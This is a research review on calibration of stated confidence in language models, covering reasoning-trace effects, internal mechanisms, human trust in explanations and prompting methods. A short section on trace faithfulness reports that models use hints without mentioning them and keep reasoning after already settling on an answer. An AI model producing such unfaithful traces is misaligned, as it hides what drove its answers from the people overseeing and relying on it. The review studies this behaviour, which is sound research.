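To separate the effect of reasoning length from that of question difficulty, researchers could let a model settle on an answer, then randomly assign it to stop, continue reasoning, write the same amount of irrelevant text, or read a relevant document it hadn't seen. They would then ask the model how likely its original answer was to be right. In separate runs, they would let the model change its answer to see whether the extra reasoning improved accuracy.

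If long traces predict errors only because hard questions produce long traces, adding irrelevant text should not change confidence. If continued reasoning inflates confidence, the model should become surer of its original answer by about the same amount whether that answer is right or wrong. If the reasoning is a real check, confidence should rise more for right answers than for wrong ones.

Braun and colleagues ran part of this experiment on Gemma 4. They took 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and inserted a count from 1 to as high as 20,000 before the same answer. Uncertainty scores that add up values over all tokens rose as the count got longer, and scores that average them fell, although nothing relevant to the answer had changed. A measure of uncertainty based on the model's internal activations at the end of the trace changed a little and then levelled off. This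 suggests that length alone has little effect on the model's internal uncertainty, at least on very easy questions. But Braun and colleagues didn't ask the model to state its confidence, and a list of numbers contains no arguments for the answer. Testing whether repeated arguments make a model surer of a wrong answer would require harder questions and text that defends the answer.

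## Do the written reasons show what the confidence rests on?

Counting to 20,000 had little effect on Gemma 4's internal uncertainty, so when a long reasoning trace changes a model's confidence, the cause is probably something other than length. It might be the trace's content, such as how many rival answers the model considers, or its wording, such as how often the model writes "wait" or "perhaps". The reported confidence might also come from internal signals that never appear in the text. Reading a trace is a good way to check the reported confidence only if the trace's content strongly affects it.

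### A second model reads the trace

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested whether R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which Yoon, Zeng and their colleagues also studied, can use an internal estimate of its certainty or has to form one by trying different answers in its text. If it can use an internal estimate, its stated confidence should be informative even without a reasoning trace.

They asked 270 open questions drawn from five factual and mathematical sets, cutting traces off at a chosen length or adding "Wait," to extend them. For comparison, they had the model answer each question ten times without reasoning and grouped the answers by meaning. They then calculated the *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

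$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers with meaning $k$. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, while a split of five, three and two has an entropy of 1.03. In the last column of the table, AUROC is for this entropy, and the share correct is for the most common answer.

| Questions | Measure | No trace | Trace of about 220 tokens | Ten short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
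| Factual | Share correct | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Factual | AUROC | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | Share correct | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics | AUROC | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

On factual questions, a short reasoning trace made stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although accuracy hardly changed. Podolak and Verma think the trace explores alternative answers in sequence, much as repeated sampling does in parallel. A model that has to date a treaty might write 1648, consider 1658, then return to 1648. Its final confidence would then summarise how many alternatives came up and how well they held up.

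If that is right, anyone who reads the trace should be able to reach a similar estimate. Podolak and Verma gave the traces to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked it to predict the first model's answer and confidence. When the traces were about 3,400 tokens long, the second model's uncertainty could be used to detect the first model's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the first model's stated confidence.

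However, the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57. They were about equally good at finding errors but often differed on which answers were doubtful, so the second model did not fully recover the first model's confidence. The second model may also have used its own knowledge. A trace usually repeats the question, so a model that can answer it correctly will give a lower score to a trace that leads to a wrong answer.

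Editing the trace gives better evidence that its content matters. When Yoon and colleagues removed hedges and alternatives from the trace, the same model became more overconfident. The edit caused the change, so the trace affects the model's confidence rather than only recording it.

Podolak and Verma's results don't establish their further conclusion that the model has no uncertainty signal to use until it has explored its possible answers. On factual questions, stated confidence was already better than chance without a reasoning trace, and a model trained to reason at length may be bad at reporting a signal when it has to answer at once. Classifiers applied to models' activations have also detected information about errors that stated confidence leaves out. Writing out alternatives may help a model report uncertainty that it already represents internally.

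A trace can help in this way only if it contains alternatives. *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* reports five experiments on 17 models, in which long, deterministic traces improved performance but made the models worse at judging their own answers. If a model takes nearly the same path every time, its traces contain few alternatives for its confidence to reflect.

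### Phrases that go with high confidence

Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, looked for the phrases that make models confident. They collected traces from nine models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions, added "So, the answer is" to each trace, and measured the probability of the chosen option. The results therefore apply to answer-token probability rather than stated confidence.

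They then predicted that probability from the phrases in the trace. With $y_i$ for the probability after trace $i$ and $f_i$ for its phrase counts, scaled so that long traces don't dominate, they chose the weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl(y_i - f_i^{\top}\beta\bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |\beta_j|.$$

$D$ is the number of traces. The second term penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero, which leaves a short list of phrases that help prediction. Phrases had one to five words, not counting common words such as "the".

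In the version of R1 distilled into Qwen, "looking options" and "answer wait let" were associated with high confidence, and "really stuck" with low confidence. But the low-confidence phrases also include "km upstream" and "Pythagorean theorem", which come from mathematics problems, so their weights may reflect the type of question rather than how the model reasons. The paper's discussion lists "perhaps" among the phrases that raise this model's confidence, but the table of results gives it one of the largest negative weights.

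To test whether the phrases most strongly linked to high confidence actually cause it, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the top five in one run and to use them in another. Each cell below gives the results for the usual prompt, the instruction to avoid the phrases and the instruction to use them, in that order. The last column gives average confidence, again estimated by adding ECE to accuracy.

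| Model | ECE | Share correct | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 / 0.318 / 0.312 | 0.627 / 0.630 / 0.616 | 0.961 / 0.948 / 0.928 |
| R1 Llama | 0.245 / 0.079 / 0.267 | 0.620 / 0.251 / 0.488 | 0.865 / 0.330 / 0.755 |
| Qwen3 | 0.198 / 0.166 / 0.167 | 0.759 / 0.826 / 0.815 | 0.957 / 0.992 / 0.982 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 / 0.334 / 0.409 | 0.510 / 0.553 / 0.496 | 0.925 / 0.887 / 0.905 |
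| Phi-4 | 0.199 / 0.194 / 0.209 | 0.795 / 0.734 / 0.714 | 0.994 / 0.928 / 0.923 |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 / 0.191 / 0.197 | 0.783 / 0.795 / 0.791 | 0.974 / 0.986 / 0.988 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.121 / 0.146 / 0.148 | 0.382 / 0.282 / 0.240 | 0.503 / 0.428 / 0.388 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 / 0.205 / 0.245 | 0.274 / 0.501 / 0.297 | 0.603 / 0.706 / 0.542 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 / 0.128 / 0.132 | 0.660 / 0.654 / 0.245 | 0.945 / 0.782 / 0.377 |

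Avoiding the phrases lowered ECE in seven of the nine models. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases cause overconfidence, and that suppressing them improves calibration without reducing accuracy.

The results of telling models to *use* the phrases make this hard to accept. If the phrases raise confidence, using them should worsen overconfidence, but it lowered ECE in five models and seems to have lowered average confidence in seven. Qwen3 improved by almost the same amount under both instructions, so the benefit may have come from having any extra instruction. Qwen2.5 apparently became more confident when it avoided the phrases, and its ECE fell because its accuracy nearly doubled.

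ECE fell most in R1 Llama, whose accuracy also dropped from 62% to 25%, roughly the rate expected from guessing among four options. Its Brier score worsened from 0.615 to 0.769.

Wording can still be a useful clue to whether an answer is right, even if it doesn't cause the model's confidence. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) examined traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics problems and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that word choice was a much better indicator of accuracy than trace length.

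There is also some evidence that answer-token probability depends more on how smoothly a text reads than on whether its argument works. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) reports that confidence measures based on token probabilities hardly change when researchers break the logical links between reasoning steps. That would limit what these measures can show about the quality of the reasons.

### Inside the model

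Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce inflated stated confidence. They tested two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on three sets of factual questions. Each model gave a short answer and then, in a second step, a confidence from 0 to 99.

The researchers needed a measure of confidence that they could trace back through the network. They used *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Their measure is the average logit for six high numbers minus the average for six low ones:

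$$L = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in \{70,75,80,85,90,99\}} \text{logit}(c) \;-\; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in \{0,10,15,20,25,30\}} \text{logit}(c).$$

Zhao and colleagues then took questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the correct one, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Sometimes the model was less confident in the correct answer than in its own wrong one. They used these cases to find the connections responsible for the difference.

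Removing 3,000 of the network's connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated between 74% and 79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important components were mainly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for all three sets of questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these components add confidence to whatever answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

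Changing the ten most important components while the model stated its confidence improved calibration considerably. The researchers either replaced the components' activity with an average from the cases where confidence had fallen, or shifted it part of the way in that direction. These are the results on PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range from famous to obscure:

| Model | Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
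|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Shift, half strength | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Replacement | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Shift, half strength | 0.063 | 0.146 |

Both models started out far too confident, so part of the gain may come from lowering every confidence score, as with the flat 60% in the ten-answer example. In Llama, replacement, the strongest correction, gave a lower ECE than the half-strength shift but a worse Brier score. Since the answers were the same with both, replacement almost certainly made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

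Other experiments suggest that stated confidence reflects only part of what a model represents internally. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded answer-token probabilities and separately had each model rate its confidence in its answer on a ten-level verbal scale. They later let the models decline to answer.

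Stated confidence and answer-token probability each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, and each added information the other lacked. The correlation between them was only about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in calibrated answer-token probability. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures partially reflect a richer internal signal. That signal was a weak guide to whether an answer was correct, since the activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of just 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for calibrated answer-token probability.

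To test whether confidence causes a model to answer or decline, researchers measured the difference between Gemma's activations in 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases. They then used this difference to shift its activations towards high or low confidence on 500 other questions. Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions without any shift, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

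This is strong evidence that the activations affect whether the model answers, but weaker evidence that they represent confidence itself. The researchers had defined high-confidence cases as those where the best answer's probability was far above the probability of declining, so the difference they added may partly have been a tendency to choose or avoid the "decline" option. The push towards high confidence also made Gemma answer more questions without making it more accurate. It was right on 53.7% of the questions it answered, compared with 59.2% under the push towards low confidence.

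*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined when the same model forms the confidence it reports. The researchers disrupted the model's information about its answer, then restored the original activations at single positions in the text. The results are consistent with the model storing an assessment at the line break right after its answer and retrieving it when it has to write a confidence level, though other mechanisms also contribute. If so, a justification written after the answer may give no information about where the confidence came from.

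In all three studies, the models answered without reasoning first. The studies show that confidence can arise without written reasons, but not how much a long reasoning trace influences it. A trace and a built-in tendency to report high numbers could both affect the same confidence report.

### Traces that leave things out

Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it describes what actually determined the model's answer. One way to test this is to slip a hint into the question, see whether it changes the answer, and check whether the trace mentions it. Chen and others ran this test in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it. A reader of such a trace would see an argument for the answer but not the hint that decided it.

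A trace can also continue long after the model has settled on an answer. *Reasoning Theater*, an ICML 2026 paper, studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers tried to predict the final answer from the models' activations partway through the trace, and interrupted the models to make them answer early. They could often identify the final answer well before the text suggested the model had reached it, especially on easy recall questions. On those questions, expressions of doubt late in the trace may not reflect real uncertainty.

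Some of the reasoning did reflect changes inside the model, as backtracking and sudden realisations coincided with large shifts in its internal state. This fits Podolak and Verma's account, in which confidence depends on the alternatives a model explores, but it also means readers can't treat every alternative in a trace as equally serious.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tracked how a model's confidence in its answer changes during a reasoning trace. They found that committing to an answer early and then rationalising it strongly predicted flawed reasoning across tasks and model sizes. Early commitment isn't always a mistake, since a model that can recall a simple fact doesn't need to work it out. It is a warning sign on problems that do need working out, but a reader who sees only the text may not be able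 to tell when the model committed.

### What readers make of an explanation

Most users don't see a model's activations or answer-token probabilities, so they have to judge its reliability from what it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well 301 participants did this. Each participant saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models wrote the explanations to justify answers they had already chosen.

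In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Their estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. The token probabilities contained information about likely errors, and much of it did not reach participants through the explanations.

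The other 179 participants read responses that expressed confidence as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34.

Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, was 25 for long explanations against short ones and over 100 for short ones against none. But the extra text didn't help participants spot errors. Their AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favoured no difference. Both AUROCs are low partly because the researchers varied the wording regardless of how confident the model was, so "I am sure" didn't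 indicate a correct answer.

The longer explanations may have worked like the explanation effect, or participants may have taken length as a sign of knowledge. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is promising for honest wording, though no participant saw only matched explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they were no more accurate in the matched subset.

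Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation, including the traces of a reasoning model. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each of them eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

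| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Cases for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read a trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They also judged answers correctly as often as people who read two-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference, but these results don't support that conclusion for traces.

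The advantage of the two-sided explanation is also uncertain. The group given it accepted wrong answers about 7 percentage points less often than the group given no explanation, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. The result does fit the experiments in which considering a plausible alternative made people less confident.

In 83.0% of responses, participants said that the one-sided case helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided case afterwards, so it played no part in the AI's reasoning.

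Participants were also more likely to accept an answer when they found its trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of answers whose traces they found helpful and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they found the traces unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% correctly. The study didn't control which traces participants found helpful, so the difference may come from the problems themselves. Still, these results give no reason to treat a sense of understanding as evidence that an answer is right.

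A larger, preregistered experiment tested how traces affect people's confidence in their own work (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026, *Explaining Too Much?*). Its 559 participants did tasks with an AI system that showed the answer alone, the answer after a full trace, or the answer beside a summary of the trace. Summaries made people trust the system more but did not improve their performance, and full traces from an open-weight model made their performance worse. People in every group greatly overestimated how well they had done. This overestimation was linked to how pleasant they found the system to use, not to how much they trusted it.

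## Which prompts produce honest uncertainty?

Most people who use a language model can't read its activations or train it, but they can prompt it to explain its answer, list other possible answers or argue the opposite before it states its confidence. A prompt makes confidence more honest if it brings the stated confidence closer to how often the model is right and also widens the gap between its confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. Many prompts do only the first, either by lowering every confidence score or by helping the model get more answers right.

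Asking only for a number works badly. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) told five models to read a question, answer it and give "your confidence in this answer". Most of the values were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Across eight sets of questions, GPT-3.5 had an average ECE of 0.38 and an AUROC of 0.55, and GPT-4 had 0.18 and 0.63. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters still state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

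The wording of a prompt also affects a model's confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared confidence across different wordings of the same request and found that it varied less in larger models. A gain measured with one wording on one small model may not carry over to other wordings or models.

### Explaining the chosen answer

The smallest addition to a plain request for confidence is a request for a justification. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (Ding, Ni and Bi, 2025) tested this on three vision-language models, which had to label each answer either certain or uncertain. One prompt asked the model to explain its answer before giving its confidence, and another told it to analyse the question step by step.

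The researchers scored each prompt by "alignment", the share of answers that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. A model that gets 10% right can reach 90% alignment by calling everything uncertain, so the score says little about discrimination. But the published shares are enough to work out AUROC, which for a two-level confidence is

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\Pr(\text{certain} \mid \text{right}) + \Pr(\text{uncertain} \mid \text{wrong})\bigr].$$

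For Qwen2.5-VL-7B this gives the following values, with the share of correct answers in brackets:

| Questions | Plain request | Explanation | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyn-VQA (pictures plus outside knowledge) | 0.64 (0.18) | 0.68 (0.20) | 0.73 (0.21) |
| Visual7W (simple questions about photos) | 0.61 (0.44) | 0.63 (0.47) | 0.61 (0.49) |
| MMMU Pro (expert questions with images) | 0.51 (0.46) | 0.57 (0.53) | 0.62 (0.64) |

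Explaining helped a little on all three sets, though with about 500 questions in each, differences of a few hundredths could be chance. Accuracy also rose. A justification written after the answer can't change it, so the model may sometimes have explained first, which would make the prompt a short version of step-by-step reasoning. LLaVA-1.5, another of the three models, didn't follow the instruction to explain, and its alignment fell on every set.

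The prompt requires a few extra sentences per question. The small effect is similar to the 1980 result in which volunteers who wrote one supporting reason stayed about as overconfident as before.

### Working step by step

Xiong and colleagues also asked models to "analyze step by step" before giving an answer and a confidence. On the five question sets with reported GPT-3.5 results, average ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.25, while average AUROC stayed at 0.56. The model solved more problems but still stated confidence of 80% to 100%, so its confidence was closer to its accuracy but no more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

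GPT-4's results on primary-school mathematics are an extreme case. With the plain request, it had an ECE of 0.310 and an AUROC of 0.810. With step-by-step reasoning, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. ECE fell to 0.064 because the stated confidence was close to the accuracy, but AUROC fell to exactly 0.5 because identical confidence in every answer can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

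Reasoning first helps less on factual questions. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried three step-by-step prompts on GPT-3.5, including one that asked for reasoning about the probability itself, and found no noticeable gain in calibration.

More recent figures come from Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *REHEARSE*, who added "Let's think step by step" to questions in trivia, mathematics and academic subjects:

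| Model | Share correct | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 → 0.675 | 0.534 → 0.231 | 0.565 → 0.656 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.520 → 0.806 | 0.452 → 0.151 | 0.558 → 0.663 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.753 → 0.760 | 0.159 → 0.179 | 0.721 → 0.736 |
| o3-mini | 0.871 → 0.870 | 0.101 → 0.105 | 0.720 → 0.712 |

Llama and Gemma are ordinary models. If they were overconfident throughout, their average confidence barely fell (from 93% to 91% for Llama and from 97% to 96% for Gemma), and nearly all the drop in ECE came from more accurate answers. Their discrimination improved, unlike GPT-3.5's. The other two are reasoning models, which already do what the prompt asks, and the instruction changed almost nothing. This prompt has become much less useful as reasoning models have become standard. Yoon and colleagues' experiment with borrowed reasoning traces suggests that showing an ordinary model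 examples of slow, self-questioning reasoning may help more.

A variant from Xiong and colleagues asks the model to rate each step of its working and then multiplies the ratings:

$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{n} C_i.$$

Multiplying a model's confidence in each step gives 86% for three steps at 95% and 60% for ten. This assumes that any wrong step makes the answer wrong and that errors in different steps are independent, so the product shrinks as the working gets longer, even if the working is sound. Because long answers are more often wrong, the product might still help a little in separating right answers from wrong ones, but no prompt in the study was consistently better than the others.

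### Rating the answer as if someone else wrote it

People often find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. Xiong and colleagues therefore opened a fresh conversation, showed the model the question with a "possible answer", and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Of the prompts they tried on GPT-4, this one improved most consistently on the plain request. The model also had to analyse the answer before rating it, so the gain might have come from re-examining the answer rather than from the fresh conversation.

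Other results suggest that having an earlier answer in the conversation does affect a model's rating. Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a probability either in the same reply as its answer or in a second turn of the same conversation. The second turn gave a higher ECE on all three question sets (0.131 against 0.068 on TriviaQA, for example). Ding and colleagues found an even bigger difference on Dyn-VQA, where the share of Qwen2.5-VL's answers that were wrong but "certain" rose from 14% to 67% when the model gave its confidence in a second turn. On MMMU Pro, the share stayed at about 37%.

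*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) has the cleanest comparison, which keeps the answer the same and changes only who seems to have written it. The experiments covered six open-weight models, three benchmarks and three ways of asking for confidence. The models' confidence was up to 26% higher for their own answers than for identical answers attributed to a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's improved calibration by up to 26%.

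This fix takes only one short extra request and doesn't require access to probabilities. It removes a bias unrelated to the question, but the gain in calibration doesn't show that the new ratings are better for finding errors.

### Listing several answers at once

Tian and colleagues took their main idea from the psychology of "considering the opposite". They prompted the model with "Provide your {k} best guesses and the probability that each is correct", with k set to two or four. They took the most probable guess as the model's answer and its probability as the confidence. The table shows ECE with one guess and with four. They describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, so the values may not be comparable with those from other studies.

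| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ (science exam questions) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.068 → 0.054 | 0.234 → 0.065 | 0.389 → 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.024 → 0.041 | 0.201 → 0.056 | 0.350 → 0.198 |
| Claude 2 | 0.072 → 0.072 | 0.204 → 0.048 | 0.345 → 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.071 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.105 | 0.386 → 0.231 |

On the two sets where the models were badly overconfident, listing four guesses helped every time. On TriviaQA there was little to correct.

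Much of the gain from asking for four guesses came from lower stated confidence. Tian and colleagues also applied temperature scaling, a formula with one adjustable value that stretches or shrinks all the confidences together. They fitted it to a fifth of the questions and scored the rest. After scaling, GPT-4's ECE on SciQ was 0.084 with one guess and 0.059 with four, so most of the difference was gone. Its Brier score was better with one guess (0.165 against 0.185). Anyone with some questions whose answers are known could therefore get most of the benefit on SciQ without asking for extra guesses.

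The study measured discrimination by a model's accuracy on the questions where it was most confident, a score that also depends on overall accuracy. With four guesses, this score fell on TruthfulQA for all five models tested, while on the other two datasets it rose in some cases and fell in others. Xiong and colleagues got a better result with the same kind of prompt on GPT-3.5, with an average ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.41 and 0.56 for the plain request.

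Listing guesses has not performed well on newer models. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) compared it with asking a model whether its answer was correct and reading the probability of "Yes". Across six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, listing guesses gave a lower ECE in three and a higher one in three. Its AUROC was lower in five, with a large gap for Qwen3-8B (0.604 against 0.817). The comparison somewhat favours the "Yes" method, because a token probability can take any value while models state only a few round numbers.

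### Rating invented rivals one at a time

When a model rates several answers in one reply, it can use arithmetic to make the probabilities add up to 100%, regardless of what information it has about the answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had models rate each answer in a separate request, so the models couldn't adjust the ratings to reach 100%. The total then shows whether the ratings are coherent.

They suspected that a model tends to accept any claim about a topic it knows little about, simply because the prompt presents it. In their example, a model that doesn't know the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. A preliminary test on 1,000 trivia questions supported the idea. Qwen3-8B's total confidence across ten candidate answers tended to be higher on questions it had answered wrongly.

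Their method, called DINCO, works as follows:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It invents rival answers. Researchers with access to token probabilities use beam search, which follows several of the most probable replies at once. Otherwise they ask for a list.
3. In separate requests, the model rates its own answer and each rival.
4. A small second model checks which candidates mean the same thing and which contradict the original answer, and discounts the overlaps.
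5. The researcher divides the rating of the original answer by the total.

Suppose a model gives 0.9 to its answer and, in separate requests, 0.6 and 0.3 to two rivals. The total is 1.8, so the corrected confidence is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3} = 0.5.$$

Sieck and colleagues used the same calculation when their students rated two options separately.

The full formula allows for overlap. Write $c_0$ for the original answer, $C$ for the set of rivals and $f(c)$ for the model's rating of claim $c$. The corrected confidence is

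$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \max\Bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c \in C} f(c)\,u(c)\,k(c)\Bigr),$$

where $u$ discounts duplicates and $k$ discounts rivals that don't contradict the original answer. If the second model puts the chance that claim $d$ implies claim $c$ at $E(d, c)$, and the chance that $d$ contradicts $c$ at $K(d, c)$, the weights are

$$u(c) = \Bigl[\sum_{d \in C} E(d, c)\Bigr]^{-1}, \qquad k(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[K(c_0, c) + K(c, c_0)\bigr].$$

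Two rivals with the same meaning count half each, and a rival that rephrases the original answer counts for almost nothing. If the rival rated 0.6 in the example rephrased the original answer, the total would be 1.2 and the corrected confidence 0.75. Taking the maximum of the total and 1 leaves the rating unchanged when the total is below 1. For example, if a model rates its answer 0.5 and each of two rivals 0.1, its corrected confidence is still 0.5.

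Finally, DINCO averages the corrected rating with agreement confidence, $f_{\text{agree}}$:

$$f_{\text{DINCO}}(c_0) = \tfrac{1}{2} f_{\text{agree}}(c_0) + \tfrac{1}{2} f_{\text{norm}}(c_0).$$

If four out of five repeated runs gave the answer in the first example, its final confidence would be ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65.

Each cell in the next table gives ECE followed by AUROC. The small open models answered TriviaQA questions, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered harder questions from SimpleQA.

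| Model | Plain rating | Agreement, ten runs | Corrected rating | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.168 / 0.845 | 0.044 / 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 / 0.702 | 0.303 / 0.713 | 0.218 / 0.791 | 0.121 / 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
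| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.105 / 0.662 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

The correction improved both calibration and discrimination in all five models, unlike a general warning to be careful. It can improve discrimination because the divisor varies by question. A model loses most of its confidence when it accepts every rival and keeps it when it rejects them.

DINCO works less well for people who can see only a model's text. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin had models state their confidence as a number and list rival answers, DINCO's ECE was still low (0.161 for GPT-4.1 and 0.079 for Gemini), but its AUROC was 0.605 and 0.697. Ten repeated runs without any ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of about 0.75 for both models. Without the check for overlap, the corrected rating of Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.358, which is worse than with no correction.

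DINCO with five runs and five rivals takes about 32% more computation than ten repeated runs. The extra computation seems worthwhile, since even a hundred runs of Qwen3-8B did not bring agreement confidence up to DINCO's level. However, if a model assigns 0.95 confidence to a common misconception and almost none to the rivals, DINCO's correction will not fix the error.

### Arguing for assigned sides

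*Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces Collaborative Calibration, a method in which several copies of a model argue with one another. First, a group of models answers the question by different means, such as step-by-step reasoning, writing a program or searching the web. Then six copies of GPT-3.5 each receive one of the answers to defend. They write arguments, rate each other's arguments for logic and factual accuracy, and read one argument for their answer and one against it. Each copy then votes again, explains any change in its confidence and gives a new confidence score. The final confidence is the average of these scores.

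The closest comparison is with a method that also uses six runs, and combines their agreement with their stated confidence:

| Questions | ECE, repeated runs → deliberation | Brier score, repeated runs → deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Primary-school mathematics | 0.657 → 0.086 | 0.620 → 0.213 |
| Date puzzles | 0.092 → 0.055 | 0.162 → 0.130 |
| Science exam questions | 0.053 → 0.035 | 0.094 → 0.129 |
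| Ambiguous factual questions | 0.052 → 0.026 | 0.098 → 0.126 |
| Trivia | 0.055 → 0.070 | 0.050 → 0.062 |
| Business ethics | 0.141 → 0.132 | 0.201 → 0.203 |

ECE fell on five of the six sets, but the Brier score got worse on four. When calibration improves and the Brier score worsens, either discrimination has fallen or accuracy has moved closer to 50%. Yang and colleagues don't report AUROC. The large gain on mathematics probably has little to do with argument, because some first-stage models could write programs to do the calculations. This prompt also takes the most compute in this group, because it needs several rounds of requests for each of six copies.

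Arguing can raise a model's confidence when it doesn't weigh both sides. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates between ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They assigned the sides, and after each of three speeches the models privately stated their chance of winning. One side has to lose, so the stated chances should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both models finished above 75%.

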